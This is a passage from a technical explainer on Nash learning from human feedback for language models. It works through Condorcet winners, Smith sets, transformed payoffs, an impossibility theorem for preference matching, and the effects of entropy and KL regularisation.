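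Munos and colleagues say the experiment illustrates the method and does not aim to show that it is better than RLHF. The two methods used different learned models, and the researchers did not tune each method's settings.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the predicted outputs more directly in a smaller experiment. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. One population had the same preference pattern as the earlier example with five labellers, where the Bradley-Terry fit put X above the Condorcet winner Z. The model trained with RLHF named the colour corresponding to X almost every time, and the model trained with a Nash method named the one corresponding to Z. When they removed the third colour, the RLHF model switched to the Condorcet winner, and the Nash model still chose it.

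Another test used a cycle with three equal groups. RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while the Nash method produced each colour about a third of the time. The Nash method can therefore avoid collapse, but we can't tell from this test whether it reproduces the equilibrium probabilities or the first-choice shares, because both are one third for every colour.

### How developers train and test it now

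More recent methods usually avoid the separate reinforcement-learning step. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) describes a family of losses that work directly on pairs of responses. The developer samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference between them, and trains the next policy to increase the log-odds of the winner over the loser by a fixed amount. The amount is the same however clear the win is. But because each response is pushed up when it wins and down when it loses, the average change still depends on its win rate against the current policy, as the theory requires.

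Their own method, MNPO, measures the increase against a weighted mix of several past policies to make training more stable. They applied it to Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, MNPO scored 52.3 per cent, compared with 48.0 for INPO (an earlier Nash method), 45.6 for DPO and 43.9 for SPPO (another self-play method). On AlpacaEval 2 the scores were closer, from 54.4 for DPO to 57.3 for MNPO.

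Wu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better handling of preferences that form cycles. But human labels are expensive, so the preferences in this version came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each response. Preferences derived from a single score can't form a cycle, so the improvement must have another cause, such as more stable training.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged. For each prompt, they sample N responses and use a preference model to compare every pair. They compute the equilibrium over those N responses and draw the answer from it. If A, B and C from the cyclic example all appeared in the sample, and the preference model were exact, the answer would follow the equilibrium exactly. A faster variant replaces the exact calculation with repeated small updates.

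They also prove a limit on how far the result can be from a true equilibrium. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the preference model, and let K be 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. If the number of samples, N, is at least 4K log(2/e), the best opponent's win rate is at most 50 per cent plus 1.5 × e × K. With reference probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent and an error of 0.05, N must be at least 74, and the limit on the opponent's win rate is 87.5 per cent. With a million possible responses, K is at least a million, so the bound is useless unless the preference model is almost perfect. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

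In practice the method seems to do better than its bound suggests. In the reported experiments, both variants clearly beat the base model on three datasets and matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on TL;DR. But a win rate only measures how often a judge prefers a policy's responses, not whether the policy produces different opinions in the proportions that people hold them.

### When one response takes everything

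Whether Nash learning matches human preferences depends on which policy the game selects when training succeeds. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty and assuming no two responses tie, the game has an equilibrium policy that always gives the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. That policy is then the only equilibrium.

To see why, suppose that always giving y is an equilibrium. If another response beat y, an opponent could switch to it and win more than half the time, so no response beats y. With no ties, y must then beat every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes gives another response, so no such policy can be an equilibrium.

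In the consistent example, Nash learning therefore gives A every time, although 40 per cent of people have a different first choice. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Nash learning and unpenalised reward maximisation select the same single response. So when a reward model fits the preferences perfectly, switching to Nash learning doesn't make the responses that minorities prefer any more likely.

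Liu and colleagues are more optimistic because a Condorcet winner is unlikely when a few labellers compare many responses. But under the Luce model, this is because the panel is small. If the developer hired enough labellers, the mixed policy would disappear unless the top responses tied.

Without a Condorcet winner, every equilibrium mixes at least three responses. If it mixed only two, one would beat the other, and an opponent could win by always giving the stronger one.

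An equilibrium policy gives only responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Suppose a policy gives a response outside the set 10 per cent of the time, and its opponent is the same policy with those responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 100 per cent. When the original policy gives a response from inside the set, both policies are drawing from the same distribution, so each wins half the time. When it gives a response from outside, the opponent wins more than half the time. The opponent therefore wins more than half the time overall, so the original policy is not an equilibrium.

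However, an equilibrium can leave out members of the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each entry in the table is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Majorities prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, y3 to y4, and y4 to y1, so all four responses are in the Smith set. The only equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each and never gives y4, even though two thirds of people prefer y4 to y1. Against this mix, y4 wins (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 of the time, or 44 per cent, so including it would weaken the policy. When the Smith set has exactly three responses, the unique equilibrium uses all three.

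### Why a mixed policy need not match

The cyclic example has a Smith set of three, so we can calculate its equilibrium. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Because the policy uses all three responses, each must win exactly half the time against it. If one won more often, an opponent could exploit this, and if one won less often, the policy would be better off without it. Measuring every contest by how far it is from 50 per cent gives three equations:

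- For A, which beats B by 0.3 and loses to C by 0.1: 0.3b − 0.1c = 0
- For B, which loses to A by 0.3 and beats C by 0.1: −0.3a + 0.1c = 0
- For C, which beats A by 0.1 and loses to B by 0.1: 0.1a − 0.1b = 0

So a equals b, and c is three times either. The policy gives A 20 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 60 per cent, although their first-choice shares are 40, 20 and 40 per cent.

In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A beats B by the largest margin. Only B beats C, so a policy that often gives C will often lose to an opponent that gives B. Because A beats B so heavily, giving A occasionally is enough to offset those losses.

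C's share can therefore change even if nobody changes their mind about C. Suppose that half of the people who rank C, A, B switch to C, B, A. The first-choice shares are still 40, 20 and 40 per cent, and C's results against A and B are the same as before. But only 60 per cent now prefer A to B, so all three margins are equal. The policy now gives each response a third of the time, which reduces C's probability by almost half.

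Munos and colleagues use their own example of a preference cycle to argue that the equilibrium fits the diversity of human preferences better than reward maximisation does. The example has three types of people, each with a preference about only one pair. Thirty per cent prefer y2 to y1, 35 per cent prefer y1 to y3, and 35 per cent prefer y3 to y2. Reward maximisation always gives y1, while the equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent. The equilibrium is more diverse, but it gives y2, which the smallest type prefers, a larger share than y3, which a larger type prefers.

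They add that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the population changes, whereas reward maximisation can jump from one response to another. This is true near their example, but the equilibrium can jump too. Suppose C's majority over A in the cyclic example shrinks to 51 per cent while the other two contests stay the same. The equilibrium is then about 24 per cent A, 2 per cent B and 73 per cent C. If two more people in every hundred come to prefer A to C, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium jumps to 100 per cent A.

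Removing a response can have an equally large effect. If B is removed from the original cyclic example, C beats A 60 per cent of the time, and the equilibrium's probability of choosing C rises from 60 to 100 per cent. So the independence that Maura-Rivero and colleagues demonstrated with three colours is guaranteed only when the equilibrium never uses the removed response. Removing a response it does use can change the relative probabilities of the others.

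Here are the outputs of the methods so far on both examples, as percentages for A, B and C:

| Method | Consistent example | Cyclic example |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice shares, for comparison | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| Reward maximisation without a penalty | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Preference-matching RLHF | 60 / 30 / 10 | 43 / 25 / 33 |
| Nash learning without a penalty | 100 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 20 / 60 |

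In the cyclic example, a developer who cares about representing people's opinions would give up very little by choosing the policy that matches first choices (40/20/40) instead of the equilibrium. The best opponent beats the matching policy 52 per cent of the time, while no opponent can beat the equilibrium more than half the time. Both policies give a random person their first choice 36 per cent of the time.

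### Changing the payoff

In Nash learning, a policy's payoff is the preference probability itself, but a developer could transform it first. Shi and colleagues study games in which the payoff is Psi(P(y over y')) for some function Psi. The policy maximises the average payoff and the opponent minimises it. They work out which functions keep the useful properties of the original game, again assuming no ties:

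| Property | Condition on Psi |
|---|---|
| Always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one | Psi(t) ≥ Psi(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Psi(t) < Psi(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Also gives a mixed policy if there is none | Psi(t) + Psi(1 − t) ≥ 2 Psi(1/2) for all t, and Psi(t) < Psi(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Never leaves the Smith set | Psi(t) + Psi(1 − t) = 2 Psi(1/2) for all t, and Psi(t) < Psi(1/2) for t below 1/2 |

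The last two rows apply to functions that are continuous at 1/2. All three conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

The condition for Condorcet winners is weak enough that Psi does not have to be increasing. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner guarantees a payoff of at least Psi(1/2). If a policy sometimes gives another response, the opponent can bring its average payoff below Psi(1/2) by always giving the winner. So the only optimal policy is to give the winner every time. Shi and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary even when there are only two responses. For instance, if the payoff for losing were at least as high as for a tie, always giving the less popular response would also guarantee Psi(1/2), so always giving the winner would not be the only optimal policy.

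To get a mixed policy when there is no Condorcet winner, the payoffs for a win and a loss of the same size must add up to at least twice the payoff for a tie, Psi(1/2). The policy can then guarantee an average payoff of at least Psi(1/2) by copying whatever mix of responses its opponent uses. No single response can guarantee that average, because each one loses to some other response.

The logarithm of the preference probability is a natural payoff that fails this test. Suppose that A, B and C form a cycle in which every majority is two thirds, and that a fourth response, D, loses to each of them by 51 to 49. A policy that always gives D gets at least log 0.49, or −0.713, against any opponent. Any policy that gives only A, B and C averages −0.732 against an opponent that chooses among those three with equal probability. A clear loss lowers the logarithm more than a clear win raises it, so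 the game selects D even though D loses to every other response. Shi and colleagues use a cycle with a narrow loser like this to prove that the condition is necessary.

If the payoffs from a win and a loss add up to more than those from two ties, the policy can leave the Smith set in a different way. Shi and colleagues use an example with two cycles of three responses, where every response in the upper cycle narrowly beats every response in the lower one. Contests within a cycle now have a high average payoff, so the policy does best in the same cycle as its opponent. The opponent does best in the other cycle, so both mix the two. The policy gives the lower cycle about 23 per cent of its probability if the payoff is the square of the preference probability, majorities within each cycle are two thirds, and the upper cycle wins by 51 to 49.

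Staying inside the Smith set therefore requires the payoff for a win to be as far above the payoff for a tie as the payoff for the corresponding loss is below it. One player's gain is then the other's loss, and the earlier argument about removing responses from outside the Smith set also works for the transformed payoff.

The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), meet this condition. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal r(y) − r(y'), so the opponent's choice does not affect which response is best for the policy, and the game reduces to reward maximisation. Shi and colleagues describe the game with this payoff as a natural generalisation of RLHF to preferences that no reward model can represent.

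In the cyclic example, the log-odds payoff gives A, B and C probabilities of about 18, 18 and 63 per cent. A payoff of 1 for any majority win and −1 for any loss gives each a third. This payoff is not continuous at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues prove that it also stays within the Smith set. No balanced payoff can produce the first-choice shares of 40, 20 and 40 per cent, because A and B always have equal probabilities. A's probability depends on the margin between B and C, B's depends on the margin between C and A, and both majorities are 60 per cent.

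### What the preference model must get right

Developers only have a model's estimates of the true preference probabilities. Shi and colleagues point out that we can treat estimation error as another transformation of the payoff, so their conditions also describe which errors are harmless.

When there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning finds it as long as the preference model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in each comparison involving the winner, and treats a response compared with itself as a tie. With ten responses, the model has to get nine of the 45 majorities right. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so if the true share is 60 per cent, estimates of 51 and 99 per cent lead to the same policy. This is an advantage over a fitted reward model, which can put the wrong response first even with exact data. But it is hardest to tell which response the majority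 prefers when opinion is nearly even, and an error there changes the policy completely.

Staying within the Smith set also requires the estimates of P(y over y') and P(y' over y) to add up to 1. True preference probabilities always do, but a neural network that takes two responses as ordered input may give 0.7 for one order and 0.4 for the other. According to Shi and colleagues, several preference models in use do not guarantee a sum of 1, including the one that Munos and colleagues used.

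A bias towards whichever response comes first can reverse a majority preference. Suppose that 52 per cent of people prefer A to B, and the preference model adds five percentage points to the first response, which is always the policy's own. The policy then appears to win 57 per cent of the time when it plays A against B, and 53 per cent when it plays B against A. If the developer sets a response's win rate against itself at 50 per cent, the optimal policy gives A only 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, because the policy now gains by differing from its opponent and the opponent gains by copying it. If the model also added five points when comparing a response with itself, the bias would be constant and the optimal policy would always give A.

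The simplest fix is to query each pair in both orders, subtract the second estimate from 1, and average the result with the first. Hosseini and colleagues instead query each pair once and set the reverse probability to 1 minus the estimate. This guarantees that the two probabilities sum to 1 and takes half as many queries, but the estimate may still depend on which response came first.

Neither repair makes the estimated probabilities accurate, and their exact size matters when the equilibrium is mixed. Suppose a model estimated A's share against B in the cyclic example at 70 per cent instead of 80. It would still have every majority right, and the probabilities in each pair would still add up to 1, but the policy's probabilities would be 25, 25 and 50 per cent instead of 20, 20 and 60.

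## Games with a transformed payoff: the impossibility theorem

With a suitable payoff, a game between policies always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one and stays inside the Smith set when there is none. To match preferences in the consistent example, the game would need a unique solution that gives A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the preference probability achieves this matching for every set of Bradley-Terry preferences. Their theorem covers games without a penalty on the policies. Adding an entropy term makes exact matching possible, but only with one kind of payoff.

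### Why ordinary payoffs fail

Bradley-Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner, the response with the highest reward, so no Condorcet-consistent game can match them. This rules out using the preference probability or its log-odds as the payoff, as well as any payoff that depends only on which response wins.

A payoff that matches preferences would have to break the condition for Condorcet consistency, for instance by paying more for a loss than for a tie. With only two responses, this can work. Consider the following payoff, which is an illustration and not a published proposal:

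Psi(P) = (1 − P) × (P − 1/2)²

The payoff is zero when both players give the same response. When their responses differ, the payoff is higher for giving the less popular one. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee. The payoff is then 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012 for giving tea against coffee and 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 for giving coffee against tea. A policy that gives tea 70 per cent of the time has an average payoff of 0.3 × 0.028 = 0.0084 against tea and 0.7 × 0.012 = 0.0084 against coffee. Any other mix has a lower average payoff against one of the two, so the only solution is to give tea 70 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for any other split.

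With a third response, the method no longer matches people's preferences. On the consistent example, this payoff produces a policy that gives A 84 per cent of the time and C 16 per cent, and never gives B, although 30 per cent of people rank B first. The theorem shows that no smooth payoff avoids this kind of failure once the number of responses can vary.

### What the theorem assumes

Shi and colleagues start from a target policy p that gives every response a positive probability. They look for a table of payoffs that makes p the solution of the game, where each entry is what the policy receives when it gives response i and the opponent gives response j. They impose four conditions:

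- When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C.
- When they give different responses, the payoff is f(p(i)/p(j)) for some smooth function f.
- Neither C nor f depends on the target or on n, the number of possible responses.
- The target is the only solution for the policy.

The theorem says that no payoff meets all four conditions for every target.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio p(i)/p(j) can be recovered from comparisons. If x is this ratio, the preference probability is x/(1 + x), so any function of the preference probability is also a function of x. The individual probabilities are much harder to obtain, because each requires a sum of exp r over all possible responses. For a language model, that sum is impossible to compute, and n is also unknown.

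Requiring a unique solution excludes a trivial answer. If every payoff were the same, every policy would be a solution, including the target, but training would not favor the target over any other policy.

The conditions allow C to differ from f(1), the payoff for two different responses that are equally popular. The theorem therefore also covers games whose payoff does not have the form Psi(P), and the impossibility for smooth Psi is a special case.

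### The proof

Let T(j) be the average payoff of the target policy against an opponent that always gives response j:

T(j) = C × p(j) + sum over all i other than j of p(i) × f(p(i)/p(j))

If the target is the only solution, T(j) must be the same for every j. Ordinary Nash learning fails this requirement on the consistent example, where the matching policy wins 41 per cent of the time against A, 58 per cent against B and 79 per cent against C. The opponent would always give A, and the policy could then do better by giving A more often.

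To see why a unique solution requires equal payoffs, suppose that the opponent's equilibrium policy never gives some response. We look for a small change to the target that alters its payoff by the same amount against each of the other responses. This condition gives n − 2 equations, and requiring the changes in probability to add up to zero gives one more. With n − 1 equations and n unknowns, a nonzero change always exists. Its reverse also satisfies the equations, so we choose the direction that doesn't make the unused response more attractive to the opponent. Because the target gives every response a positive probability, a small enough change leaves a valid policy, which is a second solution. This contradicts uniqueness, so the opponent must use every response. The opponent only uses responses that hold the target to its lowest payoff, so the target's payoff must be the same against every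 response.

In the paper, the lemma behind this step has one inequality reversed for a player who maximises. This doesn't affect the argument, because uniqueness turns all the inequalities into equalities.

The payoffs T(j) must be equal for every possible target, so they must stay equal when the target changes. Move a small amount of probability from response l to response k, and leave the rest alone. For any other response j, the rate at which T(j) changes is

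g(p(k)/p(j)) − g(p(l)/p(j)), where g(x) = f(x) + x f'(x)

This rate must be the same for any two opponents, j and m. Rearranging the equation shows that

g(p(k)/p(j)) − g(p(k)/p(m))

has the same value if we replace k with l. It therefore depends only on p(j) and p(m). Call this value K. Shi and colleagues argue that K must be zero, so g takes the same value at every ratio:

f(x) + x f'(x) = C3

The left side is the derivative of x f(x), so x f(x) = C3 x + C2 and

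f(x) = C3 + C2/x

Only payoffs of this form are still possible. If we put this f back into the formula for T(j), each of the n − 1 other responses contributes C2 × p(j), and the total is

T(j) = C3 + (C + (n − 1) × C2 − C3) × p(j)

The probabilities p(j) can differ, so T(j) is the same for every j only if the bracket is zero, that is, if C3 = C + (n − 1) × C2. Because C, C2 and C3 do not depend on n, this equation can hold for two different values of n only if C2 is zero, and then C3 equals C. The payoff is then the same constant for every pair of responses, so every policy is a solution, not only the target.

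The argument requires at least five responses: the opponent's two options, two responses that exchange probability, and a fifth that lets the combined probability of those exchanging responses vary. The payoff for tea and coffee is not a counterexample because it involves fewer than five responses.

### Closing a gap in the proof

Setting K to zero needs an extra assumption. (This check and the next are not in the paper.) Shi and colleagues apply the relation for g repeatedly, each time shrinking the ratio by the same factor and adding another K to the equation. If g approaches a finite value as the ratio goes to zero, the sum of these K terms cannot grow without limit, so K must be zero. g does approach a finite value when Psi is smooth on the whole interval from 0 to 1, but a function can be smooth at every positive ratio and still have no finite limit at zero.

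The logarithm is such a function. Without the extra assumption, multiplying x by a given factor must always change g by the same amount, and the smooth functions with this property are a log x + b. The payoff can then have one more term:

f(x) = a log x + C3 + C2/x

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log x is the log-odds, so the published step skips the payoff that corresponds to RLHF.

The theorem still holds, because the extra term adds −a log p(j) to T(j), along with an amount that is the same for every j. T(j) is then the sum of a constant, a multiple of p(j), and −a log p(j). Unless a is zero, the graph of this sum against p(j) curves in the same direction everywhere, so it can't take the same value at three different probabilities. Therefore, a must be zero if the target has three different probabilities.

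The formula for f also shows that knowing n would not help a developer whose payoff is a smooth function of the preference probability. As two different responses become equally popular, P approaches 1/2, and the payoff between them approaches Psi(1/2). That is also the payoff when both players give the same response, so f(1) must equal C. For a fixed n, however, the proof allows only

f(x) = C + C2 × (1/x + n − 1)

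At x = 1 this is C + n × C2, which equals C only if C2 is zero. So with five or more responses, a smooth payoff cannot match preferences, even when the developer designs it for that exact number of responses.

### Two games that do match

Shi and colleagues give two payoff tables that achieve matching by breaking the theorem's conditions. In one, the payoff is p(i) + p(j) when the responses differ and 2p(i) − 1 when they are the same. On the consistent example, this gives the following table, with the policy's response in the rows and the opponent's in the columns.

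| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

A policy of 60, 30 and 10 per cent earns 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.46 against A, and it also earns 0.46 against B and C. Any other policy earns less against at least one of the three, so this solution is unique. But the developer has to know the target probabilities already to fill in the table, and someone who knows them can sample from the target directly, without a game.

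The other table depends only on the ratios and n. The payoff is −p(j)/p(i) when the responses differ and n − 1 when they are the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(j)/p(i) is the odds that people prefer the opponent's response, so the developer can calculate it from comparisons.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −0.33 |
| C | −6 | −3 | 2 |

The matching policy now earns zero against every response. Against A, it earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 0. This solution is also unique. The policy does well when it gives the same response as the opponent, and to avoid a loss it must give each response with its target probability.

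This game is sensitive to errors in n. If the developer believed that there were six responses instead of three and set the diagonal to 5, the solution for the consistent example would be 50, 31 and 19 per cent.

Training would be difficult even with the right n. Two independent samples from a language model are rarely identical, so the policy would almost never receive the large payoff n − 1. With a million equally likely responses, it would receive 999,999 about once in every million pairs and a small loss the rest of the time. Even a paraphrase of the opponent's response would count as a different response and result in a loss.

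A developer does know n if the game covers only a short list of candidates, as in the inference-time method of Hosseini and colleagues. With A, B and C as the candidates, the table above would give exactly 60, 30 and 10 per cent. But the game isn't needed here, because under the Bradley-Terry model the developer could compare every candidate with A and choose each with probability proportional to its odds of being preferred to A.

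### Payoffs that are not smooth

The proof differentiates f, so it does not apply to a payoff with a kink or a jump. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a merely continuous payoff could match preferences, and no later paper seems to have answered the question. The following unpublished, unreviewed argument suggests that the answer is no.

Let s and t be the target probabilities of two responses that the opponent might give, and let x be the probability of a third response. We can move probability between two other responses and require the payoffs to stay equal without differentiating. For a continuous payoff, this shows that x × (f(x/s) − f(x/t)) must be a straight line in x. We then replace f with a smooth weighted average of its values over a narrow range of ratios on a logarithmic scale. The average satisfies a relation of the same kind, and because it is smooth, it must have the form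 a log x + C3 + C2/x. As the range narrows, the average approaches f, so f has this form too. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Values at isolated points don't affect the averages, so the same reasoning covers payoffs with a finite number of jumps, with one exception for the value at 1/2. If no two responses tie, the preference probability is exactly 1/2 only when a response is compared with itself, so a developer can set Psi(1/2) separately from the other values. Setting Psi(1/2) to n − 1 and Psi(P) to −(1 − P)/P everywhere else reproduces the second matching table. A discontinuous payoff can therefore match preferences for a known number of responses, but no payoff of this kind works for every number of responses.

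### Adding an entropy term

Shi and colleagues also leave games with a penalty for future work, and they point out that Xiao and colleagues achieved preference matching in RLHF by changing the penalty. A similar change works in a game. Suppose that each player receives, on top of the payoff, tau times the entropy of its own policy. By the same calculation that gave the optimum of RLHF, the best reply to a fixed opponent gives each response a probability proportional to

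exp(average payoff of the response / tau)

When both players reply in this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people who choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination between several language models, uses the fact that this equilibrium is also the Nash equilibrium of the game with the entropy terms included. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with both KL and entropy terms converged to this equilibrium in a small test game based on counting up to a number.

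Now suppose the payoff is the log-odds, which equal r(y) − r(y') under the Bradley-Terry model. The opponent's term is the same for every y, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The policy therefore gives y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/tau). When tau is 1, this is exactly the preference-matching policy, for any rewards and any number of responses.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no table of payoffs for pairs of responses can include the entropy of a whole policy. But the opponent doesn't affect the result, so under the Bradley-Terry model the game is just preference-matching RLHF with an unnecessary second player. Like preference-matching RLHF, it also encourages meaningless text because it has an entropy term without a reference policy.

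The game differs from RLHF only if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In the cyclic example, the first-choice shares of A, B and C are 40, 20 and 40 per cent. The game gives these responses about 40, 23 and 37 per cent of the time, and preference-matching RLHF gives them 43, 25 and 33 per cent of the time. The game comes closer to the first-choice shares, but partly by luck. In the earlier variation with three equal majorities, those shares are unchanged, but the game gives each response a third of the time.

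Among continuous payoffs that are equal in size and opposite in sign for a win and the corresponding loss, only the log-odds give preference matching with an entropy weight of 1. The proof uses the theorem's method. At equilibrium, the average payoff of each response minus the logarithm of its probability must be the same for every response. The log-odds satisfy this condition for every target. If another payoff did too, subtracting one condition from the other would cancel the logarithms, so the average difference between the two payoffs would have to be the same for every response. This is the theorem's problem with f(1) and C both equal to zero. With at least five responses, as the theorem requires, its only continuous solution is zero everywhere. For an entropy weight of tau, the payoff must be tau times the log-odds.

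But log-odds are hard to estimate. If three labellers compare tea with coffee and all choose tea, the observed share is 100 per cent and the log-odds are infinite, so no entropy term can keep coffee in the output. Shi and colleagues mention a related objection by Azar and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that RLHF and DPO are prone to overfitting. Azar and colleagues instead used the preference probability itself, which is always between 0 and 1.

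### Why the preference probability does not match

Nash learning also uses the preference probability as its payoff. On the consistent example, no entropy weight makes this game match. Against the matching policy, A wins 58.6 per cent of the time, B 42.5 per cent and C 21.1 per cent. At equilibrium, the difference between two win rates, divided by tau, must equal the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For A and B, this requires

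tau = (0.586 − 0.425) / log 2 = 0.23

and for B and C it requires

tau = (0.425 − 0.211) / log 3 = 0.20

No single weight satisfies both equations. A weight of 0.21 comes close, giving 61.2, 28.5 and 10.3 per cent, so the error on this population is small.

The compromise does not carry over to other prompts. With two responses, the weight that gives an exact match is (P − 1/2) / log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of people who prefer the more popular response. The weight is close to 0.25 when people are almost evenly split, 0.18 when they split 90 to 10, and 0.11 when they split 99 to 1. A developer who used 0.25 for every prompt would match close splits well, but would turn a split of 90 to 10 into one of 83 to 17. Even if everyone preferred the same response, the policy would give it only 88 per cent of the time.

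A different penalty can fix the two-response case. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, study games with a general penalty and describe the sum of squared probabilities as a common choice. Suppose the payoff is the preference probability, and we subtract a quarter of this sum for each player's own policy. With two responses, the equilibrium then matches every split exactly. The table shows the results for three responses, as percentages for A, B and C.

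| Payoff | Penalty or bonus | Consistent example | Cyclic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice shares, for comparison | | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| Preference probability | Entropy, weight 1 | 39 / 34 / 27 | 35 / 31 / 34 |
| Preference probability | Entropy, weight 0.21 | 61 / 28 / 10 | 40 / 23 / 37 |
| Preference probability | Squared probabilities, weight 1/4 | 67 / 33 / 0 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
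| Log-odds | Entropy, weight 1 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 23 / 37 |

The game with the squared penalty exactly reproduces the first-choice shares in the cyclic example and in any other population made up of the same three rankings. But it never produces C in the consistent example, which a reward model can represent perfectly. A developer who tested the game only on prompts with two responses, or only on cycles of this kind, would wrongly conclude that it matches preferences in general.

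### Keeping the reference policy

In practice, developers use a KL penalty towards a reference policy rather than entropy alone. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, show that the resulting equilibrium for Nash learning gives each response a probability proportional to

ref(y) × exp(win rate of y against the equilibrium policy / tau)

They call this "the fixed point every NLHF algorithm is chasing".

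Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the formula lets training multiply the reference odds between two responses by at most exp(1/tau), which is about 2.7 when tau is 1. The earlier reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often as tea, although 70 per cent of people prefer tea. The win rates of the two drinks differ by 0.2, so when tau is 1, training raises the odds of tea by a factor of only 1.22, and the tuned model suggests tea 1.2 per cent of the time. With RLHF and the same tau, it suggested tea about 2 per cent of the time.

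With the log-odds as the payoff, the KL-regularised game gives the same policy as RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model. It therefore matches preferences only when RLHF does, and replacing the reward model with a game does not remove the bias from the reference policy.

### What is known about regularised equilibria

Several papers from 2026 study whether a regularised equilibrium exists, how well a developer can estimate it, and whether training reaches it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), treats the unique equilibrium of the KL-regularised game as the aligned policy, although it need not match preferences. The survey uses the duality gap to measure how close a policy is to this equilibrium, so a policy that matches preferences can have a positive gap. For the consistent example with the preference probability as payoff and an entropy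 weight of 1, the gap is zero at 39, 34 and 27 per cent and positive at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the shares that match preferences.

Cai and colleagues also sort training algorithms by their guarantees. For some, including SPPO, the theory covers only the average of the policies from all rounds, while for others, including INPO and COMAL, it covers the final policy. This matters to a developer who wants particular probabilities, because people normally use the final policy.

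Estimation errors have less effect in a regularised game. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who estimates the preference model and computes the equilibrium of the estimated game. They measure how far the best opponent can push the resulting policy's payoff below one half, with the penalties included. Their bound on this shortfall is proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error reduces the bound to a quarter. The result assumes that preferences depend on response features in a particular way, but preferences can be cyclic, and the result holds for a wide range of penalties, including entropy, KL and squared probabilities. The squared bound gets worse as the penalty gets weaker, and without a penalty their method gives only a bound proportional to the error itself.

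A penalty also prevents the sudden jumps that occur in ordinary Nash learning. Ma and colleagues show that when the payoffs change, the equilibrium moves by at most the size of the change divided by a constant that measures the strength of the penalty. In the earlier variation on the cyclic example, the share preferring C to A fell from 51 to 49 per cent, and A's probability jumped from 24 to 100 per cent. With an entropy weight of 0.21, the same change raises A's probability only from about 47 to 48 per cent. This is an improvement for a developer who wants small changes in opinion to have small effects on the output, even though the probabilities do not match those of the population.

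Halpern and colleagues report that, when individual choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average benefit, up to small terms, among methods that see only anonymous comparisons. The guarantee still holds when the developer adds a KL penalty of any strength with any reference policy, but only relative to policies at least as close to the reference as the learned policy. A poor reference therefore lowers the standard as well as the result.

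Horwitz and colleagues change the game in a way the impossibility theorem does not cover. They apply a risk measure to a response's results against the opponent's different responses, instead of averaging them. This can give more weight to the worst results. They prove that the regularised game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. In their experiments, safety improved without a statistically significant fall in the win rate.

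Their game uses preference probabilities as payoffs and does not aim at preference matching. If the payoff were the log-odds, the policy would still match preferences under the Bradley-Terry model after the risk adjustment. Adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the risk measure, so the risk-adjusted payoff of y is r(y) plus a term that depends only on the opponent. With an entropy weight of 1, the policy is therefore still proportional to exp r(y), whichever risk measure the developer chooses.

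## Several reward models instead of one

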